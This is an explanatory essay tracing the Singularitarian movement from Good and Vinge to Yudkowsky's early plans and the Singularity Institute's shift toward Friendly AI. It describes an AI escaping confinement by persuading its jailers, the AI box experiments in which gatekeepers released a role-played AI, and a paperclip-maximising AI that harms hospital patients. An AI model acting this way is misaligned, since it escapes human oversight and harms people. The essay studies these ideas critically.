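# Singularitarians and the Organisations Founded to Build AGI Safely

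## What the Singularity means and why it raised the question of control

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence. Around 2000, a small group began calling themselves Singularitarians because they thought such intelligence was desirable and worked to bring it about. They founded an institute and ran conferences, and their arguments influenced a series of organisations, including DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders gave safety as a reason to build advanced AI themselves. People in and around these organisations have disagreed ever since about who should build advanced AI, how much of their work they should share, and whether anyone should build it at all.

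Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people across most kinds of intellectual work, unlike a program that only plays chess. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. This definition is ambiguous when developers intend something that most of humanity does not want.

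### Good's intelligence explosion

The central argument is older than most of this vocabulary. It goes back to 1965 and to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, as catalogues now date the paper, reasoned roughly like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever.
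2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

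The definition carries steps 2 and 3 almost by itself. Step 4 is the weak one. That a machine can design a better machine tells us nothing about how much better the new one is, or how long the design takes, and an explosion needs both answers to come out right. There is also a gap between surpassing any one person and surpassing a whole profession. Thousands of engineers with a century of accumulated tools design today's machines, and a machine that beats the best of them individually might still add only modestly to what they achieve together. (Running many copies of the machine would narrow this gap, at the price of a lot of hardware.)

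Good attached a proviso to step 5. The machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good wanted the machine to supply the method of control, so its makers would have to trust its advice before they had the method. They could ask an honest and cooperative machine how to keep its successors that way, but any other machine's answer would be useless, and they may be unable to tell the difference. Somebody therefore has to get the first machine's disposition right without its help.

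Good nevertheless argued at the start of the paper that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. By 1998 he had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note from that year, which the writer James Barrat later made public, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible for people to prevent the machines from taking over.

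### Vinge, and three meanings of one word

In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He called this moment a "singularity", comparing it to the centre of a black hole, because the world would then pass beyond human understanding. A physicist's equations stop giving usable answers at a singularity, and a novelist has similar trouble predicting what characters far cleverer than any human would do.

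Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. AI was only one of the routes he described. Large computer networks might "wake up" along with their users, people might link themselves closely enough to computers to count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly.

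Vinge accepted Good's runaway process but was not reassured by the proviso. He thought a machine of the kind Good described would be no more a tool of humanity than humans are tools of rabbits. He also didn't trust confinement. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with helpful advice that also happened to set them free.

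Vinge did not expect a ban to work either. He argued that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantage that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". But he also wrote that humans are "the initiators", free to set the initial conditions and so make some outcomes more likely than others. Together, these ideas make up most of the safety-minded builders' argument that, since someone will build AGI anyway, it is better for people who care about safety to build it first or stay at the forefront. Vinge did not draw that conclusion himself. He gave more attention to amplifying human intelligence, which he thought was an easier route to superhuman intelligence, though he had doubts about how safe superhuman people would be.

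By the 2000s, people were using "Singularity" for several claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, distinguished them in a September 2007 post for the institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2007). He identified three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder "strong" claim.

The *accelerating change* school, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, observes that technological change speeds up further change. People expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lifetimes. In the strong version of this view, progress follows smooth, usually exponential curves, so one can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive.

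Vinge's *event horizon* school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, so the future becomes different in kind once technology improves on those brains. According to the strong version, this future is absolutely unpredictable, because you would have to be at least as smart as a superhuman mind to know what it would do, just as you would have to play chess at the level of the computer Deep Blue to know its next move.

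The *intelligence explosion* school, which includes Good and Yudkowsky, holds that intelligence produces technology, so if technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a runaway chain reaction, and the process reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

Yudkowsky argued that the schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending a smooth curve of progress to 2099 means predicting what the event horizon school calls unpredictable. It also assumes that progress stays on the same curve after machines take over the research, which the intelligence explosion school denies.

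The three meanings have different consequences for control. If progress follows a smooth curve whatever any one group does, the choice of builder hardly affects the date. If the future past the event horizon is absolutely unpredictable, careful preparation is pointless, because nobody can say which preparations help. That claim of unpredictability looks too strong, since a spectator who cannot foresee Deep Blue's next move can still foresee that it will win, because its programmers built it to win. Only the intelligence explosion makes the outcome depend heavily on one particular machine and what its makers put into it. Most of the later disputes about who should build AGI rely on this meaning, even where the disputants have dropped the word "Singularity".

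### How fast a loop has to be

A small calculation shows what separates an explosion from ordinary progress. Suppose an AI system's first improvement to itself takes 24 months, and each later improvement takes half as long as the one before. The times are 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Their sum never passes 48 months:

24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … = 24 / (1 − ½) = 48

If the first improvement takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, an unlimited number of improvements fits into four years. The tenth takes about a day and a half. If every improvement takes two years, ten of them take twenty years and there is no explosion. The table adds an intermediate case, in which the times halve until they reach a minimum of one month.

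| Improvements completed | Months, each half as long as the last | Months, halving with a one-month minimum | Months, each as long as the last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 3 | 42 | 42 | 72 |
| 5 | 46.5 | 46.5 | 120 |
| 10 | just under 48 | 51.5 | 240 |
| 20 | just under 48 | 61.5 | 480 |

Nobody could use the dates of the first five improvements alone to tell which of the two halving cases was happening. Improvements can also keep speeding up without producing an explosion in this strict sense. If the second improvement takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter as long, and so on, each improvement takes less time than the one before, but the total time still grows without limit.

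The example treats all improvements as equal in size, although fifty tiny ones might amount to very little. It also assumes that each improvement adds enough research ability to halve the next wait, even as researchers use up the easy ideas. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky took this to be the central open question. He called it the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. The example also assumes no minimum waiting time and no physical limit on how intelligent a mind can become.

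The floor depends on what the AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, in which AI writes better AI programs, from loops in which AI improves chip design or chip production. Better software only has to wait for the next model to train, while more chips may have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. The software loop, which AI will probably automate first, therefore comes nearest to the halving case. If it stalls, an explosion that also draws on better chips could still follow.

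### Why the builder matters

If two projects follow the halving schedule and one is three months behind the other, the lead is trivial at first. The leader finishes its first improvement at month 24 and the rival at month 27. At month 45 the leader has made four improvements and the rival three. By month 48 the leader has made as many improvements as physical limits allow, while the rival has just finished its fourth. If every improvement took 24 months instead, a three-month lead would never amount to more than one improvement.

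The later history stems from the inference that whoever starts a fast loop of self-improvement may decide the outcome, because rivals would have no time to catch up and bystanders would have no time to object or repair mistakes. It then matters a great deal both who the builders are and how careful they are, since a well-meaning team may still lose control of a system it cannot align, and a team that wants power may gain it if it can align its system.

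The inference depends on self-improvement being fast and staying inside one project. Yudkowsky treated whether the explosion would be local or distributed as a separate question. His main opponent on it, the economist Robin Hanson, expected faster growth to spread across many firms that trade and copy from each other. In that case, any one builder's virtue would have little effect on the outcome, and laws and competition would matter more. Leaked ideas, staff moving between firms and a shared dependence on the same chip factories all support Hanson's view. Even if self-improvement is fast and local, Good's premises are compatible with either trying to be the careful builder who gets there first or trying to ensure that nobody gets there until somebody knows how to do it safely.

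### How far AI speeds up AI research today

Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study its internal research for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Either those estimates are too high, or most of the individual gains don't translate into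 faster model improvement. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (lower is better), provides a different kind of evidence. Kaplan (2026) pointed out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it leaves out whatever a model gains from later reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 models to calculate that the loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, compared with 0.022 a year before, or roughly seven times as fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist,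 credits most of that acceleration to long-term research and investment in compute, and a smaller part to automation, in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He also thinks AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

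## The first Singularitarians, 1991 to 2000

The word "Singularitarian" comes from the Extropians, a circle of libertarian technology enthusiasts who talked mostly by email during the 1990s. They were transhumanists, who wanted to use science and technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and an Extropian as anyone who sought to increase it. Max More recalled in the Roots of Progress newsletter that he had started the Extropy Institute with another graduate student and no money, but its mailing list drew people who later became well known. The prominent members listed in *a double feature on the extropians* include Yudkowsky, Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the three people its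 author thinks are most likely to have invented Bitcoin.

Extropians liked coining words, and More (2001) kept a lexicon of them. "Deep anarchy", More's own term from 1989, is the view that the state does not really exist and that people can abolish it only by changing their beliefs and behaviour. "Disasterbation" is idly fantasising about catastrophes without considering how likely they are or how to prevent them. Mark Plus contributed "evoluture", a half-serious name for an organism produced by evolution.

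Plus also coined "Singularitarian", in 1991 according to a definition that Yudkowsky (2001) wrote for the same lexicon. The word originally meant someone who believes in the concept of a Singularity. The date is hard to check because only paying members could read the Extropians' list in its early days, and nobody archived those messages, as Yudkowsky (1999) learned from another member.

### From believer to activist

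Yudkowsky was already impatient with people who believed but did not act. In November 1996 he wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune* magazine. The Extropians used the word for machines that build things molecule by molecule. Several Extropians had talked about inviting this person to join them, but none had done it. Yudkowsky (1996) complained in *Nanotechnology* that actually doing something was apparently a foreign concept to them.

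In *Singularity mailing list*, Den Otter (1998) proposed getting rich to set up a research facility for superintelligence, and Mitchell Porter responded by creating a list to discuss what superintelligence would be like. That December Yudkowsky (1998) called himself "a fanatic Singularitarian". He wanted something smarter, more powerful and more ethical than himself to exist, and if he had a genie, he would happily wish for a Singularity instead of working towards one. He did not care how it came about or what happened to the human race afterwards.

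By February 1999 the label had a personal variant, "Yudkowskian Singularitarian". Yudkowsky (1999) mentioned in *Becoming adverbs* that he still had a message, apparently from Porter, containing the phrase. According to Yudkowsky's later account on the Alignment Forum, when he decided to build a movement he asked Plus for ownership of the word "Singularitarian", and Plus agreed. He then redefined it to require activism, which excluded anyone who thought a Singularity was certain but did nothing about it.

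### The 1999 mailing list

The movement first gathered on a restricted mailing list. Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST*, announced it to the Extropians on 5 April 1999 and set the launch for 11 April. The attached charter gives the launch date as "Sunday, March 11th", which must be a slip, because 11 March was a Thursday that year and 11 April was a Sunday.

Yudkowsky designed the list to address three complaints about the Extropians' discussions. They said too little about what to do now, included nobody with the resources to do anything, and contained too many poor posts. He approved each member himself. Applicants could send their intended first post, a link showing why he should be eager for them to join, or a description of their skills and the projects that interested them. He expected most messages to be announcements. Members had to treat posts as semi-confidential unless the author marked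 them public.

He wanted to attract internet tycoons, AI researchers and science fiction authors. He reasoned that Singularitarians had plenty of brains and very little money, so membership standards should follow supply and demand. He would relax the requirement of dedication enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested, but would hold enthusiasts without resources to the strictest standards of intelligence and relevance.

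Yudkowsky also limited debate. A member could post an article, another could respond and the author could answer, but anyone who wanted to continue had to wait a week and write a counter-article of equal quality, or take the argument to the Extropians' list. Members could vote on disputed matters, and he wanted at least 80% support before anyone began a sentence with "Singularitarians believe". Posts had subject tags for business ideas, projects, requests for help and ways of popularising the Singularity.

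Members could not discuss whether a future was desirable in principle. They also could not discuss philosophy or ethics, except to briefly cite an ethical principle against a specific proposal for immediate action or to suggest one as worth popularising. These rules were sensible for a list meant to get things done, but a member who had come to think the whole project was a mistake could argue that only elsewhere, away from the donors and researchers Yudkowsky hoped to recruit.

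A later mailing list, SL4, took its name from Yudkowsky's scale of "shock levels". The scale runs from zero, for people comfortable with the technology already around them, to four, for people who can calmly consider the Singularity and minds vastly beyond their own. When an Extropian suggested that New Age believers would score high, Yudkowsky (2000) put them at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He explained that a high score requires being able to consider a technology calmly, as well as knowing about it.

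Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's scale of future shock levels* recommended the scale as a tool for "memetic engineering", the deliberate shaping of ideas so that they spread, and added that no level was the correct one. That caveat matters when people use the scale to choose their company, because someone who has thought hard about superintelligence and finds it alarming may score lower than someone who is calm because they haven't seen the problem. On SL4 itself, the scale was used in practice to skip introductory material. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky told newcomers that the group usually preferred advanced topics to the basics.

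### What a Singularitarian had to accept

The movement's fullest statement of belief dates from 1 January 2000. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, set out nine principles for people who wanted greater-than-human intelligence and worked to create it. An earlier draft had tried to make every principle an absolute test, one that would apply even to AIs, and he found that this required so many qualifications that most principles stopped being interesting. Four survived as parts of the definition. He offered five more as descriptions of what most Singularitarians thought, which a member could reject without losing the name. (The surviving text is a revision from April 2001, so it also contains some later thinking.)

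The first definitional principle, *Singularity*, allows a wide range of predictions. A Singularitarian could expect enormously faster economic growth that ends poverty, or a planet rebuilt as computers with every human uploaded into a private paradise, or could decline to predict anything. Yudkowsky thought these beliefs shape a person's character but should make little difference to how they divide their efforts. That seems wrong, because which project finishes first matters far more in an intelligence explosion than in a smooth economic boom.

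*Activism* excludes people who only believe, but it is a matter of degree. Yudkowsky scored helping when an opportunity arises at 25%, looking for opportunities at 50%, and planning and creating them at 80%. He accepted that many members were waiting for something to do, but they needed at least the will to act.

The *Ultratechnology* principle requires the Singularity to be a natural event that people cause with technology, which excludes supernatural means such as chanting a spell. A religious person could be a Singularitarian, and could even believe that the Singularity would trigger Armageddon, as long as the belief didn't affect the engineering. The principle also rules out a Singularity that must come for moral reasons whatever anyone does. Yudkowsky made the principle a strict requirement because he expected cranks to hijack the idea of the Singularity once it became public.

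*Globalism* most distinguished Singularitarians from other people who wanted superhuman intelligence. It excluded anyone who wanted a private Singularity, such as a person who hoped to be the first upload and leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky called such people posthumanists. Altruism was not required. Singularitarians could seek godhood if they thought it was open to everyone, and could even expect the Singularity to exterminate humanity if they accepted that it would kill them too. Those who thought that the first group to build AI would control the universe had to be willing to let another Singularitarian build it. In practice, however, the name did not belong to any one group. Sandberg's *Transhuman Page* listed a mutual aid society for "Transtopian Singularitarians" among other sites on the subject.

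Yudkowsky himself doubted that the first group would win everything. He argued that the forces involved would be so much larger than any difference between humans that they would affect all humans alike, like a tidal wave crossing a pond. This argument works if a superintelligence's goals don't depend on who built it. If builders can choose its goals, a small difference between two teams could become a very large difference in what the superintelligence does, and it becomes much riskier to tell another team that "your success counts as my success".

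The five descriptive principles cover Singularitarians' reasons and habits of mind. *Apotheosis* is the hope of endless growth in mind and life for every human being. Yudkowsky contrasted it with the 150,000 people who die every day, and said he was working to end all the world's suffering permanently. He allowed that apotheosis might be impossible, since a superintelligence may have no particular reason to be fond of people. He had once been sure that superintelligence implied superior ethics. He still thought this was probably true, but no longer assumed that those ethics would look like human kindness.

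*Solidarity* holds that the Singularity serves humanity as a whole. The argument for it goes like this:

1. If civilisation lasts long enough, someone will eventually create a superintelligence, whatever safeguards are in place.
2. Someone will also eventually create a superweapon, most likely through nanotechnology.
3. So people can choose only which comes first.
4. An intelligence can have a conscience and a weapon cannot, so the intelligence should come first, and as fast as possible.

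Step 4 needs more support. An intelligence can have a conscience, but we can't infer from this how likely the first one is to have it, and a superintelligence without a conscience is itself a superweapon. Yudkowsky also argued that delay would be pointless, because it leaves the basic options unchanged while people now alive die of old age. His four grandparents, all still living, were among those he wanted to save. People would die during a delay, but it could also change the odds of each option if researchers used the time to learn how to give a machine the right goals. Yudkowsky even suggested that a superintelligence certain to exterminate everyone might be a goal humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless to him than dying in a nanotechnological war.

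Under the principle of *Intelligence*, members should value intelligence above any ideology, including Singularitarianism. Yudkowsky reasoned that nearly everyone in the past, including his earlier self, had been wrong about deep questions because they lacked arguments discovered later. He presumed that greater minds would find more such arguments. He also meant the principle to guard against fanaticism, or at least stupid fanaticism.

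*Independence* makes the Singularity each member's personal goal. If every other Singularitarian died, the last one would carry on. In his example, Alice gives Bob a million dollars for a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. Alice isn't Bob's patron and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is using the others to reach a goal they all share. He added that an organisation of a thousand people exists only as a delusion spread over a thousand minds, a view very close to More's deep anarchy. He conceded that this principle might reflect his own philosophy more than anyone else's.

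The principle faced a small test that September, when John Smart asked for a vote on renaming the group "Singularians". An Extropian suggested "Eliezerarians" instead. Yudkowsky (2000) answered, "This is not a cult", and denied having authority over any other Singularitarian. Minutes later, Yudkowsky (2000) added that only the physical event mattered, and that the others should discard him if his ideas about it proved wrong. But he had written the principles, owned the word and decided who could join the list.

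### The case against suppressing technology

The last descriptive principle, *Nonsuppression*, is the most relevant to whether anyone should stop AI research. Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would inevitably lead to a very short global war. He still opposed banning or regulating the technology, for four reasons.

The pragmatic argument against bans is that they leave a technology to worse actors. If Western democracies slowed nanotechnology, rogue states or terrorists would develop it, just as refusing to build nuclear weapons could have handed victory to Hitler or later Stalin. This is a strong argument against a ban in a few countries on something their rivals can build cheaply and in secret. It is weaker where the work needs large, visible facilities, or where the rivals would accept a ban too. The nuclear example involves states with huge industrial programmes, not terrorists.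 Germany also turned out to be nowhere near a bomb, so fear of a rival can start a race even when the rival has made little progress.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does, yet if both do so, they end up worse off than if both had held back. Yudkowsky observed that for every person who thinks AI desirable and nanotechnology deadly, there is probably someone who thinks the reverse. If each side sabotages the other, both lose, and less far-sighted organisations end up in charge.

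He gave no payoffs, but a simple example shows when the comparison holds. In this example, each camp gets 1 if its own technology arrives first, 0 if the other's does, and *s* if neither arrives. The race is even when nobody interferes, and suppression always works.

| AI camp's score, then nanotechnology camp's score | Nanotechnology camp leaves AI alone | Nanotechnology camp suppresses AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
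| AI camp leaves nanotechnology alone | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| AI camp suppresses nanotechnology | 1, 0 | *s*, *s* |

As long as *s* is above zero, each camp scores more by suppressing the other, whatever the other does. A truce is better for both than mutual suppression only if *s* is below 0.5. If *s* is 0.3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and Yudkowsky is right that both camps should hold back. If *s* is 0.7, both would rather have neither technology than gamble on which arrives first, so they should agree on a joint ban. Yudkowsky would have put *s* low, because he thought somebody else would build the technologies anyway. The dilemma therefore isn't a separate ground, because it depends on a value of *s* that comes from the pragmatic one.

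His third reason is that regulation of one technology would spread to others. He warned that persuading Congress to pass a safety law for nanotechnology would lead to a law covering AI, brain implants and everything else that frightens people, and he compared it to dropping a match in a fireworks factory. Fear can spread from one technology to another, but it doesn't always. Decades of strict licensing for nuclear reactors did not lead governments to license software. His objection also depends on already thinking that regulating AI would be bad, since anyone who considers AI dangerous could see the spread of regulation as a benefit.

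The ethical ground, humility, is the most appealing of the four. Yudkowsky argued that people with evolved emotions can't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards, and that he could not presume to know better than the people developing nanotechnology, which he thought dangerous. Their research might even prove necessary for AI hardware.

It also does the most to undermine the rest of his programme. A person too fallible to block a technology is surely too fallible to rush to create a superintelligence that nobody could undo. A defender might reply that only blocking requires coercion, but everyone on Earth would have to live with the result of building it, including people who never agreed to it.

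Yudkowsky allowed two exceptions. He fully supported stopping the *proliferation* of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, though he called it suicide to suppress their development. He also allowed Singularitarians to defend themselves by directly opposing any project that deliberately moved against them or their technology. He opposed being the first to use suppression, by which he meant coercion or trying to crush a competitor instead of converting it. Singularitarians could therefore try to persuade a rival project to stop, but they could not ask a government to stop it. Yudkowsky himself would make that request of governments two decades later.

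### The Plan to Singularity

*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) was the practical counterpart to the principles. It tried to show how a small movement could create a superhuman intelligence by 2010, or preferably by 2005. These dates were Yudkowsky's estimate of the deadline for getting there before nanotechnological war, not the dates he thought most likely. The plan defined success as at least one superhuman mind with enough power to prevent catastrophe. It defined failure as the destruction of all intelligent life in the solar system, though billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

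The route was a seed AI, a program that starts out less able than people but can redesign itself, then use its improved intelligence to do so again. Yudkowsky thought that this would take a tremendous amount of original design and programming, more than any one project could realistically pay for. He therefore wanted volunteers to develop the core architecture as open-source software, whose code anyone can read, use and improve, as others had done with the Linux operating system. He argued that a good idea attracts more programmers to an open project, whereas a closed project has to pay for the work that each new idea creates.

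He thought volunteers alone would not be enough, so he also wanted to start an industry. Earlier AI companies had repeatedly failed to deliver on promises of machines that replaced human experts, and he did not want to make the same promise. His AI would begin as an unobtrusive programming tool that found bugs and made software cheaper to write. He thought AI was naturally suited to source code, and he compared a human programmer to a blind painter because people have no part of the brain specialised for code as the visual cortex is for sight. By his figure, information technology accounted for half of all capital spending in the United States, so he expected a significant cut in development costs to attract companies. Their improvements would then be added to the shared architecture.

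A nonprofit institute would pay for the prototype and the final seed AI. Yudkowsky expected to begin with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. He hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would become the main source of money, noting that even charities that ask for small donations typically get 80% of their funds from a few large donors.

He was much less open with the public than with code. He wrote that the safest path needed rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley, politicians who didn't interfere, and supercomputer vendors who either believed in the project or chose to ignore the final run. He doubted that this was possible, because it required that almost nobody outside a technology-loving minority hear about the Singularity and believe in it. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program across the internet, mainly because it would be a tempting target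 for protest and regulation. He thought Singularitarians should fight attempts to regulate AI development and evade any regulations that passed, and that the open-source project could move to Australia or China if necessary.

The plan is in tension with the principles. Under Globalism, everyone shares in the outcome of the Singularity, but under the plan most people would have no say in whether it happened. Publishing the core of a self-improving AI would also make it available to almost anyone, although Yudkowsky supported controls on the proliferation of dangerous technologies. He could hold both views only because he considered nanotechnology a danger that AI could avert.

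After he co-founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, Yudkowsky declared large parts of this strategy obsolete in a note he had added to the plan by April 2001. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the institute did not currently plan to use open source, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. The sections on how to set up an institute were out of date because the institute already existed. He kept the old strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he now expected.

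He attributed the changes largely to a better understanding of seed AI, which suggested that a team could build one with fewer resources. He did not cite fear that others would misuse the code. He had chosen openness because the job looked too big for one team, and he gave it up when he no longer thought so. He based the new estimate on design work on paper, with no working seed AI to test it against.

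### Fast and safe at once

Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ* is an account of the movement by someone other than its founder. It is undated but refers to the SL4 list and to Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI whose goals stay good for people. Worley wrote that Singularitarians wanted the Singularity "as soon as possible and as safely as possible". They expected it by about 2030, and most agreed that if it had not happened by then, a disaster would probably have prevented it.

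Gordon Worley explained the mechanism with computer chips. An AI designs a processor twice as fast as its own, moves onto it, and designs the next one in half the time. This halving schedule has no minimum wait and leaves out the time needed to manufacture each chip. Worley relied on nanotechnology to solve the manufacturing problem, although the movement's founder wanted to reach the Singularity before nanotechnology arrived. Worley thought that if nobody could work out how to write the AI, by 2040 people could, as a last resort, search through possible programs until they found a Friendly one. He did not explain how they would recognise a Friendly program before running an unfriendly one.

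Worley wrote that if people built such an AI at the time, it would very probably be unfriendly, stupid or evil. He expected that risk to fall within a few years because research that brought the Singularity closer would also make it safer, so he saw no case for delay. He advised readers who were still frightened to help develop safe versions of the technologies instead of trying to block the work. His advice depended on safety improving at least as fast as capability, and a race to meet a 2010 deadline would leave researchers little time to check whether it had.

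## The Singularity Institute turns from speed to safety, 2000 to 2013

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000 with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute gave its purpose on its tax forms as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It began accepting donations in April 2001. That July it started work on its own programming language, Flare, which it cancelled in 2003.

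The word "Friendly" makes the founders sound more worried than they were. MIRI recalled in a 2024 strategy update that they had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. The reasoning behind that assumption goes roughly like this:

1. Some things really are right and others wrong, and people find out which by thinking.
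2. A superintelligence would think far better than people do, so it would know better what is right.
3. Anyone who fully understands what is right will want to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would behave better than people do, whoever built it.

If this argument is correct, a project gains nothing by taking extra time over safety. Step 3 is doubtful because plenty of people do things they know are wrong, although this could be seen as a human weakness that a cleverer mind would not have.

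### Friendliness as a precaution

By 2001 Yudkowsky wanted some insurance in case the assumption was wrong. His goal in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) was an AI that would stay Friendly from the time it could make real-world plans until long after it had surpassed human intelligence. This ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI is limited or holds false beliefs, because a self-improving AI would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

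Yudkowsky tested a version of that last assumption in a role-playing game, the AI box experiment. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who could release it. The gatekeepers released the AI in March 2002, July 2002 and August 2005. Yudkowsky later reported losing two other games, and he kept the conversations secret. A handful of games with self-selected volunteers can't establish how often such persuasion works, but they do show that a human gatekeeper can't be relied on to resist it, even when a human plays the AI.

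The main mechanism in *Creating Friendly AI* is an ultimate goal that the AI is still learning about. The AI treats a programmer's statement about what is friendly as evidence, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature, so it can conclude that the programmer is wrong. It also regards its own code as the work of fallible people and looks for flaws that they would want it to fix.

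Yudkowsky illustrated the aim with a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both factions ultimately want fewer accidents, so a Friendly traffic controller would direct cars to whichever side is safer, whatever its programmers believed. Ideally, an AI would do the friendly thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better paper called *Creating Friendlier AI*, the AI would redesign itself to match.

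The weak point is the standard the AI uses to decide that someone has made a mistake. On the imaginary planet it can count accidents, but most moral disagreements have no agreed measure like this. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, pressed this point in a series of critiques. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) complained that the institute's earlier guidelines had relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. When someone defended the guidelines by saying they were about minds that derive their own values, Hibbard replied, in an exchange linked from his *SIAI critique*, that values can come only from other values. Some part of the AI therefore has to be right from the beginning, and its error-correcting machinery cannot repair a mistake in its own definition of an error.

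Hibbard also objected to the politics of *Creating Friendly AI*, which listed regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and selective support for good projects with a plus. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Hibbard (2003) considered neglecting the political process a fundamental error. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, whom Hibbard quoted later that month, thought the dispute was mostly about how fast AI would advance. People who expect one system to take off suddenly after a radical insight see little for a legislature to do, while those who expect gradual progress think there would be years in which laws could work.

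### The argument that changed Yudkowsky's mind

In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) described his position in 2001 as a rearguard action against the truth. He had treated Friendliness as something to do "just to be sure", and was unsure whether a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips.

In 2002 Yudkowsky was writing about how natural selection had produced human intelligence. He saw the two as opposites, because natural selection is blind and intelligence can look ahead. A reader, Emil Gilliam, asked whether Yudkowsky's AI design stayed too close to the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that engineers could not build a completely alien mind because they would not understand it. He later saw this as an excuse, similar to supposing that a flying machine needs feathers because one doesn't understand flight.

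A science fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome, with no mind or evolution behind it. He saw that minds, evolution and this effect all steered events towards narrow targets. He called anything that did this an optimisation process, which "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

Yudkowsky pictured the AI as having a model that links possible actions to possible outcomes and a utility function that scores the outcomes. The usual way to write this is that the AI picks the action *a* with the highest value of

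Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

where the sum runs over every outcome *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the AI's estimate of how likely the outcome is if it takes the action, and U(*o*) is the outcome's score. Greater intelligence means better estimates and a wider search for actions. None of that changes U, so the same machinery will steer towards whatever U rewards.

Suppose an AI that runs a wire factory is choosing between plan A, which makes 1,000 hospital beds, and plan B, which makes ten million paperclips. It chooses A if U counts beds and B if U counts paperclips. A cleverer version discovers plan C, which melts down the local hospital to make a billion paperclips. The AI that counts beds rejects C and the one that counts paperclips adopts it, though both understand equally well what would happen to the patients.

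This removes step 3 from the founders' reasoning. Learning that the patients would suffer improves the AI's predictions but gives it no reason to care. A philosopher who thinks that real moral knowledge always motivates action could answer that the paperclip AI does not really know that plan C is wrong, but even if that is right, the AI will still melt down the hospital.

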